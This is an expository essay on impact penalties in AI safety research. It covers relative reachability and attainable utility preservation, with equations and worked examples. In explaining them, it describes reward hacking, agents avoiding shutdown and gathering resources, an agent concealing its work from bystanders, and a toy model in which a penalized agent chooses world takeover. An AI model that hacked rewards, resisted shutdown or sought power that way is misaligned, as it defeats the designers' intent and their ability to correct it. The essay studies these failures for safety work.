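# Impact Penalties: A Changed Objective or Limited Optimization?

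## How a reward maximizer chooses, and where it can be restrained

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward, so that the agent scores worse the more it changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because a system that pursues one narrow task as well as it can may do a lot of damage on the way. Two versions are best known. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize the agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize it for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation.

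Suppose someone tells a very capable agent to paint one car pink and wants it to stop once that is done. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance. An agent that always takes the top-ranked plan therefore has a reason to keep painting cars, or checking the paint, long after a person would have stopped.

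If the owner now adds an impact penalty, the agent may try less hard, or it may try just as hard for a different goal, a pink car with the smallest measured impact. The difference matters because an agent that uses all its ability to search for a small impact will also find any flaws in how its designers measured impact.

It is also unclear which fault the penalty is meant to correct. The agent might do harm by seeking money, machinery and ways to stay switched on, which are useful for painting cars and for nearly everything else. Or it might do harm because the instruction was bad, for example if the car belonged to a neighbour or the owner would have hated pink. A designer who relies on the penalty needs to know whether it addresses the pursuit of power, the wrong goal, or both, because anything it misses needs another safeguard.

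### The decision process

Both penalties are defined for a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. Turner and colleagues write it as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, each a full description of the situation, including the colour of the car, the agent's position and the paint left in the tin. A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy π tells the agent what to do in each state, either by naming an action or by giving probabilities over several. Work on impact adds a "do nothing" action (∅), which Krakovna and colleagues define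 as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

The quantity that governs choice is the Q-value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, defines it as the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For a maximizer, an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected score, the policy that follows is the best one available, and its Q-values satisfy an equation named after Richard Bellman:

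Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected Q-value of the best action the agent can take next. In every state, the maximizer takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a vase stands between the agent and the car. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the car turns pink and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. The straight path brings the reward in four steps but smashes the vase, while the path around it takes six. The straight path is worth 0.99⁴, about 0.961, and the detour 0.99⁶, about 0.941. The maximizer smashes the vase for a gain of about 0.02, and would do so for any positive gain, however small. Cutting the reward to a hundredth would not make the agent try less hard. As Turner and colleagues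 note, multiplying the whole reward function by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, because it scales every Q-value by the same factor and preserves their order.

### Where a designer can step in

A designer can alter three parts of the rule: the number assigned to each action, the set of actions compared, and the instruction to choose the action with the highest number.

Changing the rewards changes the objective. If breaking the vase reduced the agent's reward by 0.05, the detour would earn more. The designer could write a penalty for breaking vases by hand, or could use an impact penalty, which subtracts reward for disturbing the world in general.

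Changing the set of permitted actions means forbidding the path through the vase whatever its Q-value. Researchers study such restrictions as constrained decision processes, and one variant permits only effects on an approved list. Krakovna and colleagues grant that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but find them too rigid as a general guard against damage. In their example, an omelette-making agent that must always be able to restore the starting state could not break any eggs, no matter how much anyone wanted the omelette. Turner and colleagues add that designers may be unable to list every constraint that matters. A cap on impact would also restrict the permitted actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raises the idea of giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. Under any of these rules, the agent still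 takes the highest-scoring action among those that remain.

The third option keeps the same scores and actions but replaces the rule "take the highest" with another, such as accepting any plan that scores above a threshold or picking at random from the better plans. Researchers call this limited or mild optimization.

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both modify the reward, so they change the agent's objective. But an agent whose drastic plans all score badly might behave much like an agent that is not trying as hard.

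### What a maximizer does with an imperfect reward

A misspecified reward is a reward function that differs from what its designers want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes researchers who wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick at the moment of release. The system learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. Turner and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that died on purpose rather than enter a level where points were harder to earn.

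Amodei and colleagues distinguish two ways designers end up with the wrong objective. In reward hacking, the agent finds an easy way to get a high score that defeats the purpose of the task, as with the brick. With negative side effects, the agent does the task, but the reward function covers nothing else in the environment. The agent is therefore indifferent to the rest of the environment and will disrupt it for even a tiny advantage. The vase example is also theirs. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the agent could still short out electrical sockets or scrape walls, and no designer will think of everything.

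Amodei and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing impact in general. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the present state of the world already reflects human preferences to some extent and disruptions move the world away from that state. They also expect side effects to be similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the hope that teaching an agent to do its task and nothing else might be much easier than teaching it the full range of human values.

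Some side effects are worse than others because nobody can undo them. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers may correct the function within the hour, but the equipment stays broken. Turner and colleagues treat design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, watch how the agent behaves, and correct the function. They ask how an agent with a faulty reward function can avoid spoiling later rounds.

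Researchers disagree about how much misspecification to expect. Thorstad thinks that gross errors are a danger mainly where designers must write the goal as a simple formula. He gave GPT-4o, a language model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what an agent would do after long training on a flawed reward. Still, the objection limits the argument from misspecification, which is strongest for an agent that takes its formula literally, as a maximizer does by definition.

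The remaining worry does not depend on any particular mistake in the reward. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off is a very poor one by its own scoring. He added that space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals. Later writers call such things convergent instrumental goals. They are instrumental because the agent wants them as means, and convergent because agents with quite different ends have reason to want the same means.

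The Bellman equation shows why a reward maximizer avoids being switched off and gathers resources. Add a state called "off", in which the agent collects no further reward. An action that leads there is worth only its immediate reward, while an action that keeps the agent running also gets credit for later rewards. The painting agent with half a car to go should therefore avoid the switch, as should the chess robot and any other agent that still has positive reward ahead of it. Resources matter because of the maximum on the right-hand side of the equation. More paint, money or machines give the agent more options, and adding options never makes the best one worse, so the only drawback is the reward the agent gives up to get them.

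Two philosophers have recently questioned how much follows from this. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents as maximizers of expected utility whose final goals are unknown, and finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, so the idea may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. It helps more with agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

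Thorstad's reply assumes that the agent also cares about other things. A maximizer rewarded only for pink cars does not, so the reply is weak against that agent. It is stronger as a reason to doubt that real systems will resemble such a maximizer.

### Three research problems

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 survey by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers eight open problems. It lists impact measures, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives as separate problems.

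Work on impact measures aimed to find a term to add to the objective that penalizes unnecessary side effects but not intended effects. For example, an agent asked to build a house for a homeless family should be penalized for stripping the neighbouring houses for materials, but not for improving the family's life.

Work on mild optimization aimed to produce agents that stop when they have achieved the goal pretty well. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that is told to make only 1,000 paperclips but still spends all its resources on making sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors are not faulty. As another example of the same problem, they describe an agent that already has an impact penalty and devotes all its resources to keeping bystanders from noticing it at work. They evidently did not expect an impact measure alone to make an agent mild.

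Averting instrumental incentives means designing systems that reliably lack the default incentives to deceive their operators or compete for scarce resources. Simple fixes tend to create new incentives. For example, if an agent is rewarded for shutting down when people want it to, it gains a reason to make them want it to shut down. Agents that are unsure of their goal and defer to people who know better may behave cautiously, but Taylor and colleagues insist that this does not remove the incentives, which would return at once if such an agent became confident of a wrong goal.

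All three problems belong mainly to what the survey calls error tolerance, the effort to keep a system safe when its objective is somewhat wrong. Value specification is the effort to get the objective right in the first place, though the survey notes that the two can be hard to tell apart.

In these terms, the question about the pink car and the agent's effort is whether a good impact measure would also produce mild optimization. Arbital treats the two as complements. A low-impact agent might leave the other cars alone but still work as hard as it can to minimize its remaining impact, whereas the owner wants the impact to be fairly low and no further effort spent reducing it. *Low impact*, a companion entry, likewise distinguishes low impact in what the agent values from low impact in how it optimizes.

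The question about power and wrong goals becomes whether an impact measure would also avert instrumental incentives, and whether it helps with value specification. Later work does not keep to the 2016 headings. Turner and colleagues offer an impact measure, but their stated purpose is to keep the correct objective achievable after the designers have specified a faulty one. They penalize both gains and losses in the agent's abilities, because escaping a shutdown counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would let the agent hide in the factory without penalty.

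## How relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are calculated

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both lower the agent's reward according to how far it has moved the world from some comparison state. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward for one step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state the agent's action leads to, and bₜ₊₁ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the difference between the two states as a number, and the penalty strength β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of deviation. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, uses the same form, with λ for β, and says that it covers most proposals in the literature.

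A fixed constraint against irreversible acts would rule out making an omelette as well as smashing the vase. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because it lets the agent weigh such acts against their reward. If an omelette is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.05 for each egg broken, the agent makes the omelette. With the same penalty for smashing the vase, the painting agent would go around it, because smashing it gains less than the penalty.

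In *AI Safety* (2018), a blog post about the method, Krakovna defines a side effect as a disruption that the agent does not need to make to achieve its objective. The formula does not test whether a disruption is needed. It treats breaking the vase differently from breaking the eggs only because breaking the eggs leads to much more reward. If going around the vase took much longer, the agent would accept the penalty and smash the vase, whether or not it needed to.

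Before either method existed, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed subtracting impact in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their AI would maximize U = u − μR, where u is its utility from the task, R its impact and μ the penalty strength. They compared the actual world with one in which the AI was never successfully turned on, and suggested several ways to measure the difference. One tracks millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Another takes a large set of utility functions and checks that knowing whether the AI was turned on makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. Krakovna and colleagues later gave a measure that a program could compute in a small environment. Turner and colleagues built on the first version of that work. They also used a set of goals, as Armstrong and Levinstein had, but measured how well the agent could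 achieve each goal rather than how well the world would score on it.

### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, b = s₀. It works well if only the agent causes changes. Otherwise, the penalty also covers changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands, which gives the agent a reason to interfere with them.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The clock's hands move in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for their movement. Krakovna and colleagues calculate this baseline by assuming that the agent takes the "do nothing" action ∅ at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from never switching the agent on, because an idle machine can still affect its surroundings. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty for a lasting effect recurs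 at every step, which can give the agent a reason to undo its own work after collecting the reward (offsetting).

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that reason. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one. The agent receives a penalty for each effect only once, at the step that causes it, and receives none if it does nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for these same two reasons.

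Turner and colleagues interpret each choice of baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world suitable for the designers' true goal. The starting state is the right comparison if the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline is appropriate if processes already under way will arrange it well. The stepwise baseline is appropriate if people and other agents keep rearranging the world in response to the agent's actions.

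The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the latest step, so the comparison shows no difference and the agent receives no penalty. Inaction rollouts fix this by using a model of the environment to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting from both the actual state and the baseline state. The penalty compares the two simulated futures, and the vase breaks only in the one that starts from the actual state.

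Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times, giving weight (1 − γ)γᵏ to the moment k steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a vase that will break in two steps is 0.99², or about 98 per cent, of the penalty for smashing it at once.

Even with rollouts, an agent can have no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. Under an inaction baseline that runs from the start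 of the task, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends that baseline, even though it permits offsetting. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline, under which the agent would close the door but would not undo its task.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so a driving agent that spills coffee in the car does no harm by comparison. Lindner and colleagues hold that the baseline should represent a safe policy, but Krakovna and colleagues (2020) disagree. They use the baseline only to represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the side-effects literature as using the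 baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. Under either view, though, a disastrous default can't be used to detect ordinary damage.

### Relative reachability

The reachability of state y from state x is

Reach(x, y) = max E[ γᵣᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γᵣ is a discount factor greater than 0 and at most 1, and the maximum is over policies. If y is three steps away for certain and γᵣ is 0.99, its reachability is 0.99³, about 0.97. If the agent can never get there, it is 0. When γᵣ equals 1, distance stops mattering and reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever arrive.

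The obvious way to turn this into a penalty is to ask how hard it has become to get back to the baseline:

d(s; b) = 1 − Reach(s, b)

Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. Breaking one vase makes the baseline, in which the vase is intact, impossible to reach, so d takes its highest value, 1. Breaking a hundred vases also gives 1, so once a task has required one irreversible act, further damage adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna calls this a "what the hell effect" in her post, and the 2020 paper notes that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would get the same penalty.

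Relative reachability therefore considers every state the agent might want to get to, and averages the loss:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0 )

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Because the formula takes the maximum with 0 separately for each state, an increase in one state's reachability cannot cancel a decrease in another's. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase. A measure of the agent's overall control might be the same before and after, in which case the agent would receive no penalty for destroying the sushi.

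Suppose an environment has ten states, and breaking a vase makes five of them permanently unreachable. With γᵣ = 1, each of those five states goes from reachability 1 to 0 and adds 1 to the sum, while the other five add nothing. The deviation is 5/10 = 0.5, so the agent loses 0.5β in reward. If a path around the vase reduces task reward by 1 and makes no state unreachable, the agent prefers that path only if 0.5β > 1, or β > 2.

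This result depends on the stepwise baseline, which applies the penalty once. The inaction baseline would apply a penalty of 0.5β at every step until the episode ended. Over ten steps, ignoring the discount on later rewards, the total would be 5β and any β above 0.2 would protect the vase, so interpreting a value of β requires knowing which baseline was used.

Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred, but less sharply than one might hope. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking the other afterwards removes one more state, adding 0.25. In a room with a hundred vases, where nothing else can change, the same calculation gives 0.5 for the first vase, about 0.001 for the tenth, and just under 1 for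 all hundred together. The deviation for a hundred broken vases is therefore only about twice that for one, and an agent that has already broken ten has almost no reason to spare the eleventh.

The penalties fall like this because the formula gives every state equal weight. For a different purpose, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps using human feedback. Suitable weights would also make the penalty the same for each vase.

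The experiments compared unreachability with relative reachability in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal that gives a reward of 50, and each step subtracts 1. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent could still push it back. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent pushed the box into the corner with every baseline. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer path, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

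### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure impact by goals instead of states. Besides the task reward R, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. The agent does not collect these rewards. For each one it learns a Q-function, so that Qᵢ(s, a) is the total it could expect from goal i if it took action a now and from then on pursued only goal i. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these totals compared with doing nothing:

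Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The comparison with ∅ at the current state uses the stepwise baseline. To detect delayed effects, the agent can instead compare Q-values at the ends of two inaction rollouts.

Since rescaling a reward function changes its Q-values but not the best policy, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scaling term, the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now:

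Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This version needs positive auxiliary rewards. The designer can also use the penalty of some mild action as the scale. The reward on which the agent acts is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and their Q-values if the agent does nothing are 10, 8 and 2. The agent considers an action that would wreck a machine useful for the first goal and clear floor space useful for the third, changing the Q-values to 4, 8 and 5. The absolute changes are 6, 0 and 3, so the penalty is 9. The scale is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the deduction is 0.67 × 9/20, or about 0.30. If the action earned a task reward of 1, the agent would receive about 0.70.

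If the penalty counted only losses, it would be 6 and the deduction would be about 0.20. The other 0.10 of the full deduction comes from the agent becoming better at the third goal.

The later paper *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) drops the scaling term and divides by the number of auxiliary goals. The same action then has an average change of 9/3 = 3. In the paper's standard setting, λ reached 0.1 by the end of training, and multiplying the average change by this value again gives a deduction of 0.30. The strengths 0.67 and 0.1 belong to different formulas, so comparing them does not show which agent is more cautious.

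### Value differences, gains and losses

Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures belong to one family, which they call value-difference measures:

d(s; b) = Σ wₓ · f( Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s) )

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ(s) is how much value the agent can get from x starting in state s, wₓ is the weight given to x, and f determines which differences count.

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
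|---|---|---|
| Sources of value x | Every state | Each auxiliary reward function |
| Value Vₓ | How easily the agent can reach the state | The most reward the agent can expect from the function |
| Weight wₓ | 1 divided by the number of states | 1 divided by the scaling term, or by the number of functions |
| f(difference) | max(difference, 0): losses only | Absolute value: losses and gains |

Attainable utility becomes reachability if the designer supplies one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 on arrival there and 0 otherwise. Turner and colleagues therefore treat relative reachability as a special case of their own method. The designer chooses the function f separately, and could count gains in reachability or ignore gains in attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two measures and the two choices of f.

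Turner and colleagues count gains so that the agent is penalized for escaping a shutdown, but doing so can also discourage it from making changes that people want. In the winding road example, the two choices of f give very different penalties. Steering leaves the agent able to reach almost everything it could have reached after a crash, so a penalty on losses alone is close to zero. A penalty on all changes would be large at every bend the agent got round, because nearly any auxiliary goal is easier to achieve from an intact car than from a crashed one.

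Turner and colleagues report that their method did better than relative reachability on their own set of small gridworlds, but they do not attribute this to the auxiliary goals. They expect that relative reachability with a stepwise baseline and an absolute-value f would pass the same tests. These results for attainable utility preservation are therefore mostly evidence about the choice of baseline and f.

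Under both measures, an effect on people counts only if it changes what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a similar point, that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Breaking someone's vase adds to the penalty only because the agent can do less with a broken vase, however much the vase mattered to its owner.

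Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a reason why protecting the agent's options might still help its owner. People may want the agent to do other jobs in the same place later, and an agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. Their method gives the agent extra reward for still being able to complete a future task, which is to reach a state drawn at random from all those it might have to reach. The agent gets full credit if it is at least as well placed for that task as it would have been under the baseline. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain outcome, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The argument doesn't cover damage that matters to people but wouldn't get in the way of the agent's later jobs.

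### Random auxiliary goals

Relative reachability requires the agent to compute how easily it can get from every state to every other, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. Attainable utility preservation needs only one Q-function per auxiliary goal, but someone has to choose the goals. Turner and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered in their gridworlds.

For each trial, the experimenters generated auxiliary reward functions, 30 by default, by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes while learning the Q-values, then for 2,000 more it mostly took the action with the best penalized score. In the Options gridworld, the agent has to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner. None of the random functions singled out crates or corners, and the designers' real preference did not have to be among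 them. The agent still reached the goal and left the crate where it could be moved, even with only five random functions.

Turner and colleagues inferred that value functions are correlated, meaning that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make many others harder too. Without this correlation, they argue, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". They also had everyday reasons to expect a correlation. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever they wanted to do there.

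A simple calculation helps explain why five random goals can be enough. Suppose that pushing the crate into the corner makes half of the states unreachable, and that for each random goal the agent would settle in the reachable state with the highest reward. Each random goal then has a 1 in 2 chance that its best state is among those lost, and the chance that this is true of none of the five goals is only 1 in 32. On this account, random goals work as a small sample from the long sum in relative reachability.

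By the same count, if the damage closed off only one state in a hundred, five random goals would detect it only about 5 per cent of the time, however much people cared about that state. Options is an easy case because the harm also destroys a large share of the agent's options. The experiment supports a correlation among goals drawn at random over states, but it is weaker evidence about the designers' own goal because that goal was not chosen at random.

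In 2020 Turner and colleagues tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, and got good results with a single auxiliary function. They wrote only that they "suspect" a heavy correlation across reward functions. The auxiliary function came from a neural network that had learned to compress views of the game into one number, not from a set of random numbers. A random projection of the view cut side effects by 48 per cent in one task, compared with an agent that had no penalty, but did much less in the other three. Using four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than using one, which surprised them because adding functions had reduced side effects in the gridworlds.

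## The penalty as a change to what is maximized

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both subtract a penalty from the reward, which gives the agent one number for each step. The argument that such an agent is still a maximizer has three premises about how that number is used.

The penalty is part of the reward. In the formula of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives r − β·d, the task reward minus the penalty, and its choices depend only on this total. A step that earns 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.3 is worth as much to the agent as an unpenalized step that earns 0.7.

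The second premise is that a penalized reward is still a reward function in the technical sense. Turner and colleagues state that it defines a new decision process, ⟨S, A, T, R_AUP, γ⟩, which differs from the original only in R. With the inaction baseline, the penalty depends on what the world would look like if the agent had never acted. The current state does not contain that information, but adding the baseline state to the state description supplies it.

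The third premise is that the agent looks for the best policy under the new reward. In Turner and colleagues' learning algorithm, the agent keeps one Q-function for each auxiliary goal and one for the penalized reward. After each step, it updates all of them by the same rule, moving the Q-value of the action just taken towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, estimated from that step. The update for the penalized reward therefore includes the maximum over the next actions. Krakovna and colleagues also used ordinary Q-learning, on the total reward.

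If the premises hold, the penalty changes the scores and leaves the selection rule alone. The agent still takes whatever comes out on top.

Turner and colleagues also prove that this learning process converges. This is not obvious, because the agent does not know its auxiliary Q-values at the start, so its estimate of the penalty keeps changing, and its reward changes too. The auxiliary Q-values converge by a standard theorem, so the penalty and the scaling term converge, and so does the penalized reward. Once that reward is almost fixed, Q-learning on it converges as well. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that never stops exploring but becomes greedy in the limit. It shows that with enough experience the agent learns the correct Q-values for the penalized reward, so any slack from poor estimates early in training disappears, but it does not show that the resulting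 behaviour is safe.

The same paper also shows that the best policy stays the same if a designer multiplies both the task reward and λ by the same positive constant. So λ is an exchange rate between reward and impact. Multiplying the painting agent's reward for a pink car by ten, with λ fixed, has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

The argument concerns the procedure that designers build. They write down a function and have the agent search for the plan that scores highest on it, so a plan with a slightly higher score wins however odd it is. This is more than the trivial point that almost any behaviour, even a random choice, maximizes some function that could be invented after the fact. As a result, as one contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, points out, telling an AI to score highly on a goal while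 keeping a penalty low works only if the designers specified both correctly.

### The comparison with regularization

The best reply to this argument comes from machine learning, where adding a penalty is a standard way to stop a system from optimizing its objective too literally. Turner and colleagues compare λ to the regularization parameter in supervised learning. A flexible statistical model can fit the noise in its data and so predict badly. Regularization adds to the error a term that grows with the size of the model's coefficients, which usually makes the model less extreme and often improves its predictions. On this analogy, a reward function is a small, noisy sample of what people want, and an agent that pursues it to the limit is overfitting.

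The simplest case is ridge regression with one data point. Let the model be y = wx, and let the data be y = 10 at x = 1. Without regularization the best fit is w = 10. Ridge regression instead minimizes

(10 − w)² + λw²

and the minimum is at w = 10/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the answer is 5. The coefficient has halved, yet the computer still finds an exact minimum, only of a different function. So the analogy doesn't conflict with the three premises. Regularization is itself a changed objective, and it shows that changing an objective can be a good way to guard against errors in it.

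It is less clear whether the same protection carries over to agents. A statistician can choose λ by testing the model on held-out data. To do the same for an agent, the designers would need an independent record of what they really want. Turner and colleagues had one because they decided in advance what counted as a side effect in each gridworld. They deducted 2 from the agent's performance score for causing it, and the agent never observed the deduction. Outside a gridworld, designers who could write such a test would have less need for an impact penalty.

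Ridge regression also directly measures what it is meant to limit, the size of the coefficients, whereas impact measures are stand-ins for something harder to define. A maximizer may therefore find plans that score low on an impact measure and still change the world a great deal. The ridge penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, so the answer shrinks smoothly as λ rises. An impact penalty need not grow that way, and if it doesn't, an agent can jump from one extreme to the other as λ changes.

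Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that λ expresses how far the designers think the reward might be wrong. One way to make this precise is to let p be the probability that the reward is wrong and treat the scaled penalty as the loss in that case. The agent should then maximize (1 − p)·R − p·Penalty/Scale, which gives the same ranking as a penalty strength of λ = p/(1 − p). The experimenters' default of 0.67 would correspond to a 40 per cent chance of error. But attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, and someone who was only unsure of the right goal would have no reason to penalize gains. Doubt about the reward therefore explains only part of the penalty. Gains are penalized to keep the agent from escaping shutdown.

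If λ represents doubt, designers should lower it as the agent gathers evidence about what people want. The painting agent might paint single cars in its first month and run the whole paint shop a year later. By then, the quality of that evidence would be almost the only limit on what the agent did.

### What a penalty can restrain

Part of the disagreement is over what "restrain" means. A designer may want weaker selection, where the agent does not always take the top-ranked plan. Quantilizers do this by sampling at random from the better part of a trusted distribution. A designer may also want less search, where the agent considers fewer plans and stops checking its work sooner. Or the designer may only want milder outcomes, where the agent chooses a plan that changes little.

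An impact penalty can produce milder outcomes, but by itself it does not weaken selection or reduce search. The agent still takes the plan with the highest score, and if it stands still, it does so because it has worked out that standing still scores highest. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, most of the agents had a perfect model of the gridworld and found the optimal plan over nine steps. With five actions available at each step, there are about two million possible plans of that length. All of these planning agents had an impact penalty, which required them to also simulate what would follow if they acted once and then did nothing.

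A penalty could reduce effort indirectly. If the painting agent had to rent a warehouse full of computers to plan its next step, the rental might count as impact, and the agent would plan less. This works only for effort that increases the measured impact. Checking the paint for the thousandth time with a camera it already owns changes almost nothing, so the agent will do it for a tiny gain in the probability that the car is pink.

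Still, milder outcomes would be enough for many purposes. For example, few people would mind an agent thinking very hard about how to paint one car, as long as it paints only one.

### When the modest plan wins

Suppose an agent has three options. It can do nothing, for a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0. It can do the narrow task its designers intend, for a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1. Or it can take over the world's resources and do the task on a vast scale, for a reward of 10 and a penalty of 20. With penalty strength λ, the options score, in order, 0, 1 − λ and 10 − 20λ.

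The narrow task beats doing nothing if λ is below 1. It beats takeover if 1 − λ > 10 − 20λ, which means λ > 9/19, or about 0.474. If λ is between 0.474 and 1, the agent does what its designers want. If λ is lower, the agent takes over, and if λ is higher, it does nothing.

If takeover is instead worth 30 and everything else stays the same, the narrow task beats takeover only if λ is above 29/19, about 1.53, but it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 1. No value of λ meets both conditions. As the designer raises λ, the agent keeps choosing takeover until λ reaches 1.5, then switches straight to doing nothing.

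| λ | Narrow task | Takeover worth 10 | Agent's choice | Takeover worth 30 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4 | Takeover | 24 | Takeover |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2 | Narrow task | 18 | Takeover |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −14 | Nothing | 6 | Takeover |
| 1.6 | −0.6 | −22 | Nothing | −2 | Nothing |

The general condition is simple. Write r and p for the reward and penalty of the narrow task, and R and P for the larger reward and penalty of takeover. The narrow task wins for λ between (R − r)/(P − p) and r/p, and this range exists only if

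r/p > R/P

so the narrow task must bring more reward per unit of penalty than takeover does. In the first example the ratios are 1 and 0.5, and in the second they are 1 and 1.5. The size of the penalty for takeover does not settle the matter by itself. A penalty of 20 is ample when takeover is worth 10 and useless when it is worth 30.

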